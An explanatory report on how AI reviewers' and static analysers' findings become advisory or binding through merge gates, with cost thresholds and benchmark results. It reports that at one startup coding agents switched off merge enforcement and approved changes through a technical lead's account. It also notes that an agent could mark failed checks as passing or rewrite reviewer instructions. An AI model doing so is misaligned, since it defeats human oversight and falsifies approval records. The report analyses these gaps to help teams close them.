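# Advisory and authoritative outputs in automated code review and analysis

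## What it means for a tool's output to advise or to decide

In code review, developers examine a colleague's change to a program's source code, usually before the change becomes part of the product. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to 1976, when Michael Fagan introduced inspections with fixed roles, written checklists and a face-to-face meeting. Open-source projects later dropped the meeting and reviewed changes by e-mail, which web platforms began to replace in the 2000s. Reviewers do more than look for defects. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) cites a classification of 570 review comments at Microsoft, in which 29 per cent concerned code improvements and 14 per cent concerned defects.

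Most code review now happens on a pull request (some companies call it a diff or a merge request), a proposed change to a codebase that shows the old and new lines together and collects the discussion about them. A successful pull request ends in a merge, which adds the change to the main codebase. *Pull request reviews*, from the widely used code-hosting platform GitHub, lists three decisions a reviewer can submit: comment, approve and request changes. The merge gate is the set of rules a pull request must satisfy before it can merge. A typical gate requires one approval from somebody other than the author and a passing run of the automated tests.

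Two kinds of tool take part in review alongside people. One is the static analyser, which examines source code without running it. It applies rules that its makers wrote in advance. Some rules match a pattern in the text, such as an unused variable. Others trace how a value moves through the program, to check whether an empty value can reach a line that cannot handle one. Each match produces a finding, with a location in the code, the rule's name and a short message. Kamalı and colleagues describe how Google brought an early analyser, FindBugs, into its review process, where it led developers to resolve more than 1,000 issues.

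An AI reviewer uses a large language model instead of a fixed list of rules. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes the current generation as systems that can inspect the rest of the repository, use development tools and produce several candidate findings. Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, posts its findings as comments on the pull request, often with replacement code that the author can apply in a few clicks. It labels each comment as high, medium or low severity and gives an overall verdict on whether the change is ready to approve. An AI reviewer can comment on things nobody wrote a rule for, such as a mismatch between a change and its description. But it is less predictable than a rule-based tool, because the team has no list of what it will check and two runs on the same change can produce different comments.

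### An invented pull request

Ana, who works for an online shop, opens a forty-line pull request that lets customers enter a voucher at checkout. An automated tool has already examined it, and her colleague Ben now has to review it.

The tool reports two findings. The first is a real bug. If a customer mistypes a voucher, the database lookup returns nothing, and the checkout crashes when the next line tries to read a percentage from the missing result. The second is a warning that a voucher worth more than 100 per cent would make the price negative. This is a false alarm, because the database rejects any voucher above 50 per cent, under a rule in a file that Ana's change does not touch.

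The pull request contains a second real bug, and the tool misses it. Each voucher is good for one purchase, but Ana's code never marks a voucher as used, so a customer can spend the same one every day. The single-use rule appears only in the written request for the feature.

One of the tool's two findings is real, so its precision (the share of findings that are real problems) is one half. It found one of the two real bugs, so its recall (the share of real problems it finds) is also one half.

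### The steps from advice to authority

A tool's output is advisory if it has no effect until a person acts on it, and authoritative if it takes effect by itself. There are several arrangements between a tool that a developer may consult and one that can merge the developer's work.

The weakest kind of output is a finding that the tool shows only to people who ask for it. The next weakest is a comment that the tool posts on the pull request without being asked. Microsoft's *Using Copilot as a reviewer in GitHub.com* was referring to this kind of output when it called Copilot's role advisory, and Copilot still leaves only a comment by default.

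A gate can also require an answer to every comment. At Bashi AI, the London startup that Manji (2026) describes in *Who Approved This?*, nobody could merge a pull request until somebody had marked its review conversations as resolved. Such a rule requires a response but not a code change, so the reply "this cannot happen, see the database rule" would satisfy it.

A block stops a merge, and blocks differ in who can set them aside. Bashi AI's gate depended on a colleague's approval rather than a tool's finding, but it blocked merges in the same way. At first administrators could merge without the approval, and most merges were made that way. In late September 2026 the company extended the rule to administrators. But anyone who can edit a rule can suspend it, and Manji reports that coding agents switched enforcement off for individual merges.

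The strongest form of authoritative output is an approval that counts as a colleague's would. In 2025, GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* still said that developers would always make the final decision on a merge. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators could let Copilot's approval count toward the required number of approvals, a setting that is off by default.

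Each arrangement leads to a different outcome for Ana's pull request. In the table, the gate is assumed to require one approval, which comes from Ben in every row but the last.

| Form of output | Crash (found) | Negative price (false alarm) | Reusable voucher (missed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown on request | Ana learns of it if she runs the tool | Ana sees it if she runs the tool | Ben may catch it |
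| Comment | Ana can fix it or ignore it | Ana can ignore it | Ben may catch it |
| Comment that needs an answer | Ana fixes it or replies | Ana writes a reply | Ben may catch it |
| Block with override | The merge waits for a fix or an override | The merge waits for an override | Ben may catch it |
| Block without override | The merge waits for a fix | Ana adds a needless check | Ben may catch it |
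| Approval that counts | The tool withholds approval until Ana fixes it | The tool may withhold approval for no reason | It merges, perhaps without any person having read the code |

### Blocking and approving

The last column changes only when the tool gains the power to approve code. More blocking power makes false alarms more disruptive but does nothing about the bugs a tool misses, because a block is triggered by what the tool reports. Approval relies on the tool having reported no problems, so the harm comes from the bugs it missed.

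People also tend to notice a wrong block sooner than a wrong approval. A wrong block delays Ana, who notices at once and has every reason to complain. A wrong approval lets the reusable voucher through without anyone objecting, and the shop may find out weeks later from its accounts. But a false alarm that delays an urgent security repair can do more harm than an approval that lets a misspelt label through. The danger of an approval also depends on whether it replaces a person's approval or is added to it. If the gate requires Ben's approval as well as the tool's, Ben still has to review the change.

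Products already separate the power to block a change from the power to approve it. Farrag and Saber compared the documentation of four coding tools. Anthropic's Claude Code has a mode in which a second model blocks the merge of a pull request that no human has approved but cannot approve anything. Cursor documents an agent that approves changes below a risk threshold. Farrag and Saber classify such mechanisms by whether they compel a check before work proceeds and, separately, by whether a person performs that check. Ben's required approval compels a check by a person, a required test run compels one by a machine, and an AI reviewer's ordinary comments compel none. According to Farrag and Saber, vendors describe all of these in the same tone, so a team cannot tell from the wording which outputs are binding.

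Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long ranked automation on a single scale. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a US aviation design standard, defines automation as a device or system doing on its own what a human used to do. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person. They applied the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. An AI reviewer that comments on code thus automates much of the analysis but little of the choice of action.

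*Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) uses such levels to describe pull requests. From level 6, a tool no longer waits for approval. The paper counted 54 merges that automation had authorised, or 0.07 per cent, in data that predate GitHub's September change. The levels are useful vocabulary but a weaker guide to what people will do. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a fellow researcher that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The scale also has a gap for code review because an automatic block and an automatic approval can sit at the same level, although the block fails through false alarms and the approval through misses.

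### Formal and actual authority

A gate's settings establish who has the right to decide, but not who actually decides. For example, GitHub can hold back automated workflows on an agent's pull request until a person clicks a button to run them. Farrag and Saber point out that someone who clicks without reading passes the same gate as someone who reads.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of the gap between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior holds the right to decide, and a subordinate makes proposals. With probability *E*, the superior has learned enough to choose for herself. Otherwise, she does best to approve the proposal, since an uninformed choice of her own might turn out worse. The subordinate has an informed proposal with probability *e*, and so in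 effect decides with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

Suppose Ben reads one pull request in five closely enough to form his own view, and the tool gives a clear verdict on nine in ten. If the two are independent and Ben follows the verdict whenever he has not formed a view, the tool settles 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of the cases, even though all its outputs are formally advisory. Overload and urgency raise the figure because they leave Ben less time to form a view. Unlike a tool, the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model has interests of his own and works harder when he has more say. In the model, rubber-stamping makes sense only if the two parties' interests overlap enough. The equivalent condition for a tool is that its verdict must match often enough what an informed Ben would have chosen.

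At Bashi AI, all 263 merges into the main codebase from 3 October 2026, excluding those by dependency bots, had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, a coding agent had submitted the only such approval through the account of Manji, the technical lead. Agents that approved through Manji's account were sometimes passing on Manji's decision and sometimes making their own, and nobody recorded which. The team had three engineers, so the proportion may differ elsewhere, but any team that lets agents approve through people's accounts will produce the same ambiguous record.

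Reviewers can also gradually lose authority in practice while still giving formal approval. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 developers through 11,429 reviews of pull requests from coding agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. Justified trust could explain part of this, since reviewers who have learned that an agent's work is sound have less to comment on. The paper favours habituation under a growing workload as the explanation, and notes that approval rates for pull requests by human authors fell in the same repositories over the same period.

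A block loses its force in the opposite way, when people routinely override it (record a decision to set the verdict aside). The rule stays in the settings but no longer stops anything. If the negative-price alarm stops Ana's team every week and Ben overrides it each time, he may soon override the verdict on the crash out of habit too.

### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

In a 1997 review of research on automation, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse." In code review, misuse means treating a tool's advisory comment as a final decision, and disuse means disregarding a tool's block so that it is no longer effective. They found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because nobody considered how rare the problem was when setting the trade-off between false alarms and omissions. If very few pull requests contain a given bug, even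 a fairly accurate detector will raise most of its alarms on sound code. They used "abuse" for automation that designers and managers introduce without due regard for its effect on the people who work with it, and argued that this can promote both misuse and disuse.

The best-studied form of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated aid reports and to stop looking where it reports nothing. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, distinguishes two errors it causes. A commission error happens when a person follows a wrong directive without checking it against other information. Ana would commit one if she added a check against negative prices without reading the database rule. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the aid failed to detect it. Ben would commit one if he looked at the two findings, assumed the other lines were clean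 and approved the reusable voucher.

Omission errors are the less obvious risk of a tool that only comments, because the tool has done nothing anyone could dispute. In Skitka's simulated cockpit, students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events their aid failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that automation bias affects both experts and novices and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Telling Ben to treat the tool's findings as advice only would therefore be a poor safeguard against the reusable voucher.

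## How a merge gate gives a finding force

A tool that finds a crash in a pull request cannot stop the merge on its own. It can post a comment, submit a review or report a check result, and the merge gate's settings determine whether any of these blocks the merge. The same message from the same tool about the same code can therefore block a merge in one repository and be only advisory in another.

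### From a comment to a block

The simplest report is a comment on a line of code. Unless a rule prevents it, the pull request can merge before anyone resolves the comment (marks the discussion as finished).

A tool can also bundle its comments into a review and give it one of GitHub's three states. A review in the "comment" state has no effect on the merge. An approval can count toward the number of approvals the gate requires. A request for changes blocks the merge in a repository that requires reviews. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, whoever requested the changes must approve the pull request before it can merge, unless somebody dismisses the review.

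The third way to report is a check, a result that a program attaches to one saved version of the code. Automated tests and many analysers report this way. GitHub's *Status checks* lists eight possible conclusions for a finished check. Success, neutral and skipped satisfy the gate, while a failure or a timeout does not.

A check can block a merge only if the repository requires it. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the settings that turn reports into conditions for merging. Administrators can require passing checks, approvals, resolved discussions, and the approval of a code owner, a person or team listed as responsible for certain files. The online shop could use the code owner rule to make its payments team approve every change to the checkout.

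Another setting dismisses an approval when somebody changes the code afterwards. Under this setting, even a comment that Ana is free to ignore can delay her. If she fixes the crash after Ben has approved, his approval lapses and he has to review the code again.

### Three gates for the voucher change

Suppose the tool posts its two findings as comments, labels both as serious and reports a neutral check.

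In the first configuration, the gate requires one approval and a passing test run. The tests pass because none of them covers a mistyped voucher. Once Ben approves, Ana can merge with both comments still open. The shop could require the tool's check too, but that would only delay the merge until the review finished, because a neutral result satisfies the requirement whatever the tool found.

In the second configuration, the gate also requires discussions to be resolved, so both comments now block the merge. Ana fixes the crash and resolves the first discussion. The second comment is a false alarm, so she writes a short reply pointing to the database rule and resolves that discussion too.

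In the third, the shop has written a small program that reads the number of serious findings from the tool's report and fails a required check if it is above zero. Ana fixes the crash, the tool reviews the new version, and the count falls from two to one, but the false alarm still blocks the merge. Explaining the database rule no longer helps, because the program reads only the number. Ana can add a needless check to her code, ask an administrator to bypass the gate, or change the tool's instructions so it stops raising the false alarm.

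Raising the severity threshold would not help her much either. Severity describes how much harm a problem would do if it were real, and a negative price would do a lot. The likelihood that the finding is correct is separate, and this gate does not use it. In all three configurations, the reusable voucher still merges unless Ben notices it.

### Anthropic's neutral check

Anthropic's managed review service detects serious bugs but leaves enforcement to its customers. Anthropic's *Code Review*, as it stood in August 2026, describes several agents that examine a pull request in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A further step checks the candidate findings against the code's actual behavior to filter out false alarms. The service then posts the remaining findings as labeled comments. "Important" means a bug that the author should fix before merging, "Nit" means a minor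 issue, and "Pre-existing" means a bug that was in the codebase before this change.

The service also reported a check, which always ended as neutral, so even an Important finding, defined as something to fix before merging, did not prevent the merge. According to the documentation, the neutral result was meant to leave existing review processes intact. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, described approval as a decision for people.

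A team that wanted to block merges could use the severity counts that the service published in machine-readable form at the end of the check's details. The team would write an automated job that finds the check for the latest version of the code, reads the counts, and fails if there are any Important findings. The data stored these under the name "normal", so a job that looked for "important" would have found nothing. The team would then make the job a required check. The three labels matter because a gate that added all the counts together would block Ana over old bugs that somebody else had merged.

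Teams could redefine the labels in the repository's REVIEW.md file. Anthropic's example reserves "Important" for problems that would break behaviour, leak data or make a release impossible to reverse. These definitions are a matter of taste while the service only comments, but once a gate depends on the count of findings with a given label, anyone who edits the file can change what merges. The file then needs the same protection as the gate's own settings.

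The check has not changed since. The late-October version of Anthropic's *Code Review* still described a neutral result in every case and published the counts. It added automatic retries for some interrupted reviews and explained that people dismiss a finding by resolving its discussion, because a reply alone has no effect. Qodex's *Claude Code Review*, a guide by a testing company that consulted the documentation on 11 November, reports the same neutral check and counts. Later that month, Anthropic launched a separate agent, Claude Approvals, which can approve changes that a team's policy permits, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026).

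Augment Code, a competing vendor, argues that a check of this kind changes nothing unless somebody is responsible for the findings and a separate gate enforces them. It gives a hypothetical example of a bug much like Ana's crash. The review flags the bug, but the check ends as neutral, the author moves on and the change is merged. Months later, the review flags the same bug in another service, again to no effect. The default settings would allow this to happen.

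### Copilot's comment review

GitHub gives Copilot a similar default by having it submit reviews in the "comment" state, so they neither count as approvals nor block the merge. People can react to Copilot's comments, resolve them or hide them as they would a colleague's. Other people can see replies to these comments, but Copilot can't, so it would not receive Ana's explanation of the database rule. When Copilot reviews a new version of the change, it may repeat comments that people have already resolved.

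Since 1 September 2026, every Copilot review has included a verdict on whether the pull request is ready to approve, but this verdict does not affect the gate. A new option lets Copilot's approvals count, but GitHub's guide to Copilot reviews describes no equivalent option for requesting changes. Copilot has therefore gained a direct way to help a change through the gate, but not one to hold it back. GitLab (2026), a rival platform, plans to let its own AI reviewer do both, under settings that the customer controls.

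Copilot's comments can still block a merge if the repository requires resolved discussions. Microsoft's training page *Catching issues early and automating reviews with Copilot* suggests turning this rule on to encourage developers to read the comments. With the rule on, developers can't merge until somebody resolves every Copilot comment. This applies whatever the comment's severity label, so a remark about a variable name blocks the merge just as the crash does. If Copilot repeats a comment after each new version, Ana may have to resolve the same discussion several times.

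A team can give an AI reviewer the power to block merges without choosing to. UKHSA's *Branch protection rules*, a standard from the UK's public health agency, requires teams that use GitHub's older form of branch protection to have discussions resolved before merging. In a repository set up that way, an AI reviewer that only comments can hold up merges from its first day.

This block is weak, however, because somebody only has to close each discussion to lift it, and GitHub does not check whether they had a good reason.

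### Severity thresholds for code-scanning alerts

GitHub's code-scanning feature displays static analysers' findings as alerts, and a rule can block a merge when an alert is severe enough. This rule is separate from required checks and gives analysers a more direct way to block a merge. According to GitHub's *Set code scanning merge protection*, a team picks a tool and then sets two thresholds for it.

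| Type of alert | Levels at which the rule can block |
|---|---|
| General | None; errors; errors and warnings; all |
| Security | None; critical; high or higher; medium or higher; all |

Suppose an analyser reports Ana's crash as a general alert and the shop has chosen "errors". The merge stops if the analyser's grade for the problem is "error" and goes ahead if it is "warning". Whoever assigned the grade therefore makes part of the decision, and may never have seen the shop's code.

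According to GitHub's *Code scanning merge protection*, an alert blocks a pull request only if every line the alert identifies is in the set of changes. This protects authors from being blocked by problems in existing code. Ana's new code looks up the voucher and reads the percentage, so an alert on those two lines can block her pull request. If she had called an existing lookup function and the alert also pointed to a line inside it, the rule would not stop her from merging the crash. The rule also exempts some pull requests from Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating third-party components.

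AI reviewers can apply their own thresholds. Adapt sells a reviewer that scores each change out of five and reports a failed check if the score is below three. A team can choose to make that check binding. Kody, a reviewer from the company Kodus, comments by default but can request changes when it finds a critical issue. Kodus' *Review Policy* recommends automatic change requests only for teams that have agreed on the thresholds and have strong automated tests, and suggests using them for security-sensitive code.

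### When a tool gives no verdict

When a tool crashes, runs out of time or exhausts its budget, a gate fails open if the change can still merge and fails closed if the change has to wait. The products and rules described here differ on this, and GitHub's own rules include both kinds.

| What goes wrong | What the gate receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review crashes or times out | A neutral check | Fails open |
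| Adapt skips a review or reaches no verdict | A neutral check | Fails open |
| GitHub skips a whole automated workflow because of a filter | A check that stays pending | Fails closed |
| GitHub skips one job in a workflow because of a condition | A success | Fails open |
| A job is skipped because an earlier job failed | A skipped check | May fail open |
| A code-scanning analysis has not finished, or the tool is missing | No result | Fails closed |
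| GitHub's code-quality analysis fails for any reason | No result | Fails closed |

The rows on workflows and jobs come from GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*. In GitHub's example, a required build runs only when a pull request changes something in a folder named "scripts". If a pull request changes only other files, the build never starts and the merge stays blocked. A gate can also let through a change it should block, which is harder to spot. If a required job depends on an earlier job that fails, GitHub skips the required job, and a skipped job can satisfy the gate despite the earlier failure.

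Anyone who builds a merge block from Anthropic's severity counts has to decide how to handle a review that times out. In that case the check is neutral and the service posts no findings. A program that treats missing counts as zero would let the change merge as if the review had found it clean. Brainchurts' *Putting an AI Reviewer in the Merge Gate*, an essay by a developer who set up a blocking AI reviewer, calls this a silent bypass. It recommends marking the change as unreviewed, alerting a person, and not treating a lack of findings as a lack of problems.

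When a gate fails closed, an outage at the vendor stops every merge, including an urgent repair, so somebody must be able to override the gate. Running out of budget can also stop merges. In August, when an organisation reached its monthly spending limit for Anthropic's service, reviews stopped until the next billing period unless an administrator raised the limit. A gate that required a completed review would have blocked every merge until reviews resumed. GitHub's code-quality rule blocks merges even when the analysis failed because the team had used up its paid computing time.

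### Who can override, and what remains on record

More people can override a block than a team may expect. If a reviewer who requested changes is unavailable, GitHub lets anyone with write access (permission to change the code) dismiss the review, although a team can restrict this right to named people. Branch protection rules do not apply to administrators unless the team turns on a setting that applies the rules to them. GitHub's newer rulesets have a bypass list, which can include software as well as people.

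People can also get around a block in ways that do not look like overrides. Anyone with write access can set the state of any check, so a person or a coding agent could mark a failed check as successful. A team can prevent this by specifying which application the result must come from. Another way is to change Copilot's instructions. Copilot reads them from the branch that contains the proposed changes, so that people can test new instructions before merging them. Ana could therefore tell Copilot, within the same pull request, to stop mentioning negative prices. Under a rule that requires resolved discussions, this would remove the block without anyone recording an override.

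Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends a stricter setup for organisations that want a person to approve every change. It warns that requiring a set number of approvals is not enough, because GitHub can count a bot's approval. The team should instead give every file a human code owner, require that owner's approval, dismiss approvals when the code changes, turn off bypass and keep the owners' login credentials away from agents. At Bashi AI, agents submitted approvals through the technical lead's account, so the code-owner rule would have achieved little without the credentials rule.

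Anthropic's guidance treats the pull request's history as the audit record because it holds the findings, the fixes and the approvals. Part of that record is temporary, since GitHub archives data from checks after 400 days and deletes it ten days later. A team that relies on a check's severity table as a record of what the tool reported would need to keep its own copy. The record can also be incomplete from the start. A resolved discussion shows that somebody closed it, but Ana's reason appears only if she wrote one. The Brainchurts essay describes a process in which people must either fix a finding or dismiss it with an explanation, so a later reader can check the reason for a dismissal.

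### Comments only, or a block?

Quorum's *AI review should be advisory by default* (2026) argues that AI reviewers should comment on code rather than block merges. Quorum sells an AI reviewer that never requests changes and shows its verdict as a label instead of a check. It says false alarms do more harm when a tool can block a merge, because each one makes work for someone, who can disagree only by overriding the tool. Quorum expects a team to start ignoring the tool after two or three wrong blocks and to disable it after about ten. A wrong comment wastes only the time it takes to read. Quorum adds that developers will heed a tool that can't block merges only if its findings are right, which pushes its makers to filter out weak ones.

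The Brainchurts essay replies that teams also stop reading comments, learning within a couple of weeks to scroll past them as they do with minor warnings from other tools. The setup it describes therefore turns every AI finding into a discussion that must be resolved before the merge. This also answers part of Quorum's complaint, since a developer who disagrees can close the discussion with a reason, without an administrator. The complaint applies more strongly to a failed check like the one in Ana's third configuration, where an explanation doesn't change the result.

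Both sides predict that developers will end up ignoring the tool, but neither offers measurements. Quorum's figures are estimates from a company defending its design, and the essay reports one developer's experience. The practical difference between them is how often the tool is wrong, which also determines whether blocking a merge is worthwhile.

The essay acknowledges a difficulty that affects blocks more than comments. When the same model reviewed the same change several times, one run found a real defect that the others missed. The essay concludes that a clean review is only a sample, and suggests running several reviews and combining their findings when the stakes justify the expense. If each review independently has a 50 per cent chance of catching Ana's crash, three reviews together have a 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 per cent chance of catching it. But the false alarms combine too. If each review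 has a 20 per cent chance of raising the negative-price alarm, the chance that at least one of the three raises it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent.

Authors can also exploit chance to get around a required check. The gate depends only on the result for the latest version of the code, so Ana could leave the crash in place and push trivial edits until a review missed it. On the same assumptions, she would have an 87.5 per cent chance of succeeding within three attempts. An open discussion is harder to evade this way, because a later review that misses the bug does not necessarily close the discussion that an earlier one started. For a tool whose output varies from run to run, requiring resolved discussions may therefore be both easier to tolerate and harder to cheat than a pass-or-fail check.

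The two positions differ less in practice than in their titles. Customers on Quorum's paid plans can set individual repositories to fail a check when the tool finds a critical security problem. The Brainchurts essay leaves formatting and other mechanical rules to conventional analysers, which give the same result every time, and limits the AI reviewer to questions those tools cannot settle. It also rules out approval by the model, arguing that people who can merge on a machine's approval will stop reading the code.

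## How error rates and costs set what a tool may decide

Whether a tool's finding should block a merge depends on how often the tool is right and how much each kind of mistake costs. The same is true of whether a tool should approve a change on its own, although a different error rate matters most. Both decisions require comparing expected costs, which are the costs of each outcome multiplied by its probability.

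### The blocking threshold

Suppose a tool flags a change, and let *p* be the probability that the change contains a serious bug. Holding a good change by mistake costs *D*, which includes the delay and the time people spend on the false alarm. An escaped bug costs *E*. A team that blocks flagged changes expects to lose (1 − *p*) × *D* on each one, and a team that lets them merge expects to lose *p* × *E*. Blocking is cheaper when *p* × *E* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*, which rearranges to

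*p* > *D* / (*D* + *E*).

If an escaped bug costs nine times as much as a wrongful hold, the threshold for blocking is a one-in-ten chance that the alarm is real. Blocking then lowers the expected cost even if almost nine alarms in ten are false.

The form of the block affects the threshold because it changes *D*. Suppose an escaped bug creates five hours of work for the shop. If discussions must be resolved, Ana's reply to the negative-price alarm takes two minutes, so the threshold is 2/302, or under 1 per cent. If the alarm fails a check, waiting for an administrator to bypass it takes an hour, so the threshold is 60/360, or 17 per cent. A tool that is right once in ten alarms would justify requiring a reply but not failing the check.

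The formula assumes that every bug the gate lets through escapes, but a comment is often enough to prevent that. If authors fix 60 per cent of real bugs after reading a comment, a block protects only against the other 40 per cent, and *p* × *E* shrinks accordingly. Ben may catch some of those too, which further weakens the case for a block.

### The approval threshold

A tool approves changes in which it has found nothing serious. Let *r* be the share of these changes that still contain a serious bug, *h* the chance that a person would catch such a bug, and *C* the cost of a human review. Skipping the review saves *C* and loses whatever the reviewer would have caught, so an approval without a person pays when

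*r* × *h* × *E* < *C*.

*h* has to be estimated for the bugs the tool misses, which may be harder to spot than average. It also depends on how carefully people read. If Ben approves everything unread, *h* is zero and removing his approval loses nothing. The shop could then either drop the approval or give Ben enough time to make it worth having.

A team that skips a review also saves less than the reviewer's time, because it loses the review's other benefits, such as improvements to working code and what the reviewer learns about the system.

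### A thousand changes

In an illustrative case, a team makes 1,000 changes, 50 of which contain a serious bug. Its tool flags 72 per cent of the bad changes and 6 per cent of the clean ones, which gives 36 real alarms and 57 false ones. The tool's precision is 36/93, or 39 per cent. Of the 907 changes it does not flag, 14 (1.5 per cent) are bad.

Blocking is worthwhile when an escaped bug does more than 57/36, or about 1.6, times as much harm as a wrongful hold. A serious bug easily exceeds that ratio, so blocking can be justified even when the tool is wrong more often than right.

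If a person would catch half of the bugs the tool missed, each skipped review loses about 0.8 per cent of *E*. Approval without a person is then worthwhile as long as an escaped bug does less damage than the equivalent of about 130 reviews, or 65 hours of work at half an hour per review. A misspelt label does far less damage than that, but a voucher that customers can reuse every day might do more.

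If a wrongful hold and a review cost about the same, the two rules allow this tool to both block and approve across a wide middle range. Above that range, it should block but not approve, as Claude Code's merge-blocking mode does.

The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column keeps the 50 per cent chance that a person catches what the tool missed.

| Assumption changed | Precision | Blocking pays if a bug costs more than | Bad changes among those not flagged | Approval pays if a bug costs less than |
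|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 1.6 holds | 1.5% | 130 reviews |
| 1% of changes are bad, not 5% | 11% | 8.3 holds | 0.3% | 670 reviews |
| 20% of changes are bad | 75% | 0.3 holds | 6.9% | 29 reviews |
| False alarms on 2% of clean changes, not 6% | 65% | 0.5 holds | 1.5% | 135 reviews |
| Recall of 90%, not 72% | 44% | 1.3 holds | 0.6% | 360 reviews |

The base rate, meaning the share of changes that are bad, has a large effect on both thresholds. When bugs become rarer, precision falls from 39 to 11 per cent although the tool is no worse. Blocking is harder to justify, and approving easier, for a team whose tests remove most bugs before review than for a team with poor tests.

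A lower false-alarm rate strengthens the case for letting a tool block code changes, and higher recall strengthens the case for letting it approve them. Each improvement does almost nothing for the other case. A vendor that reports only one of these rates has therefore supplied the main evidence for either blocking or approval, but not both.

Bug rates and costs also differ within a team, for example between a change to the payment code and a correction to a help page. A single rule would not suit both, so some teams sort changes into risk tiers with separate rules.

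### CRBugBench and the share of bugs that AI reviewers find

The 72 per cent in the example comes from CRBugBench, a benchmark that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft introduced in October 2026 in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed in 98 popular open-source repositories, and traced each one to the pull request that contained it.

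Half of the 1,000 public tasks use bugs that a human reviewer pointed out before the merge. The researchers sampled 8,639 review discussions and had a language model discard remarks about style, naming and other things that were not bugs. The other half use bugs that people reported after the merge. For these, the researchers started from the repair, found the earlier change that had last touched the repaired lines, and had a model check whether that change had introduced the problem. They examined 40 of the resulting bugs by hand and judged 37 to be concrete defects that a reviewer could have detected.

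The same procedure produced 800 tasks from two proprietary repositories at one large company. These repositories average more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 in the public repositories, and their code was not in the models' training data.

For each task, an AI reviewer receives the repository, the change and its description, with no hint that there is a bug. It lists its findings in order of severity. Three language models then decide by majority vote whether any finding matches the known bug. The main score is the share of tasks in which the bug appears among the top five findings.

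Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, scored 71.9 per cent, up from 47.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier. Much of this gain came from bugs listed after the first finding. The share of bugs that appeared as the first finding rose only from about 36 to 42 per cent, while the average review grew from just over two findings to just over six. The longer lists contain more real bugs, but a team that blocks on any finding would also have more findings to deal with.

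Opus 5 caught 79.6 per cent of the bugs that people had found before the merge and 64.2 per cent of those that surfaced afterwards. The lower figure is the better guide to what a tool adds to human review, since reviewers had already let those bugs through. LWN's *The Sashiko patch-review system* reports a similar test of Sashiko, an AI reviewer for Linux kernel patches. Its developer measured that it found 53 per cent of 1,000 recent bugs that human reviewers had missed, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model.

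CRBugBench also allows an estimate of *h*. The researchers assembled it so that people had caught half of its bugs, and people and Opus 5 together caught 82.1 per cent. Opus 5 missed 28.1 per cent of the bugs, and people had caught a little over a third of those (10.2 per cent of all the bugs). Using this value instead of one half raises the limit for approval in the example from 130 reviews to about 180. The estimate would differ in a repository with more or less thorough reviewers, and it leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

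### Which changes are hardest

CRBugBench used a regression to separate the factors that affect whether a reviewer finds a bug. The odds were lower for larger changes and for changes that mixed several kinds of file. They were also about half as high in bug repairs as in new features. Other things being equal, a bug with a 60 per cent chance of detection in a new feature would have about a 44 per cent chance in a repair. The paper suggests that the AI reviewer mainly checks whether the repair works and checks less for what else it might break.

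Visibility in the changed lines had the largest effect of any factor in the model, raising the odds of detecting a bug by a factor of 2.6. Ana's crash is visible in the changed lines, while the reusable voucher depends on a rule written elsewhere. Severe bugs were easier to find than minor ones. Programming language and repository size made no clear difference.

Performance dropped by up to 25.5 per cent on the proprietary tasks. The changed lines showed 22.8 per cent of the bugs in those tasks, against 46.1 per cent in the public ones, but that difference accounted for only a fifth of the drop. A company with a large private codebase should therefore expect a higher *r* than the public scores imply, and would do better to measure its own.

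In most misses, the AI reviewer commented on the right file but failed to identify the bug. Across the six leading models, it opened the file containing the bug in 95.6 per cent of runs and reported something about that file in 80.2 per cent, but identified the bug in only 56.2 per cent. The models ran code in just 8 per cent of their steps, and sometimes relied on the author's account of what the code did. In a task from the Selenium project, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated the intended behaviour. This is a particular problem for approvals, since the author of a change also writes its description.

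Better detection costs more, though the sums are small compared with the cost of a developer's time. A review by Opus 5 cost $2.97 on average and took just under ten minutes. GPT-5.6 Luna found about 56 per cent of the bugs for roughly 60 cents. In the example with 50 bad changes in 1,000, Opus 5 would find eight more bugs than Luna for about $2,350 more, or about $290 per extra bug. If only ten changes were bad, each extra bug would cost nearly $1,500.

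The paper concludes that present evidence supports working without human reviewers only for narrowly scoped changes where a mistake would do little harm. The approval formula supports the same conclusion, since small changes lower *r* and minor consequences lower *E*. But CRBugBench provides almost no evidence about blocking. Every task contains a bug, so there are no clean changes on which to count false alarms, and nobody checked whether the other findings in each review were correct. The 6 per cent false-alarm rate in the example is an assumption.

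### Newer models on security flaws

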